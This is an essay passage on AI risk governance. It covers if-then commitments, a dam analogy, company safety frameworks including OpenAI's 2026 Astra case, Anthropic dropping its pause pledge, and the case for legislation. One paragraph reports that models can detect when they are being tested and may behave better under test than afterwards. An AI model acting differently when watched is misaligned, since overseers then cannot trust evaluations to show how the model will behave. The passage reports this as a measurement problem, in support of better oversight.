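Deciding in advance what would make action necessary is one way to avoid choosing between early and late action. Holden Karnofsky, who then worked on AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his main example, if an AI model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must keep ordinary users from easily getting this help, and must delay the model if the protections aren't ready. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, so he has an interest in how people judge such commitments.

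An if-then commitment specifies a condition and a response, but not an outcome. The owner of the dam could promise to lower the reservoir by five metres within two days if the seepage turns cloudy. He doesn't have to say when the dam would otherwise fail, or even believe that it would. The engineer can support the promise, and so can a colleague who thinks she worries too much, because the colleague expects the owner will never have to keep it.

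Even with the promise, someone has to check the water in the meantime, and the owner needs a valve big enough to drain five metres in two days. Checking is harder with AI. Bommasani and colleagues report that models can often detect when researchers are testing them, so a model might behave better in a test than it would afterwards. Tests may also miss an ability that a determined user would find.

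Companies have dealt with this by acting before they are sure a model meets the condition. In May 2025 Anthropic added stronger protections against weapons misuse to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google said its Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks, which meant a later version might reach the dangerous level within months. Both companies accepted some false alarms to miss fewer real dangers, a tradeoff that arises in every case of inductive risk.

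### Two tests in 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its safety framework. The 2025 version of the framework describes this level roughly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, and it requires safeguards even during development. According to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the critical level.

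If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, its staff would have spent more than three weeks working with a critical model under weaker controls. It was right to act on a possibility, and it lost little by pausing because the pause was partial and temporary. But OpenAI wrote the condition, ran the tests, judged the results and chose the response. Outsiders mostly had to take its word, which is a good argument for the independent assessments that Casper and colleagues propose.

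In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped the promise in February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A serious defence of this change is that if one company pauses while its rivals build the same thing, the world may be no safer, and the most careful company loses its influence. In the action-threshold formula, the pause would remove little or none of the risk, so even a high probability of harm might not justify it. However, a promise to pause matters most when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, which is most likely when competitors are close behind. Anyone who had relied on the 2023 promise learned that the company could rewrite it before the condition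 was met.

A law could bind all the companies in a country, so none would fall behind a domestic competitor by keeping its commitments. Legislators would have to decide which capability should trigger a pause, who would test for it, and what to do about companies abroad. Such a law would restrict companies, not just require documents from them, so Li and Casado could fairly ask legislators for stronger evidence than a company needs to restrain itself.
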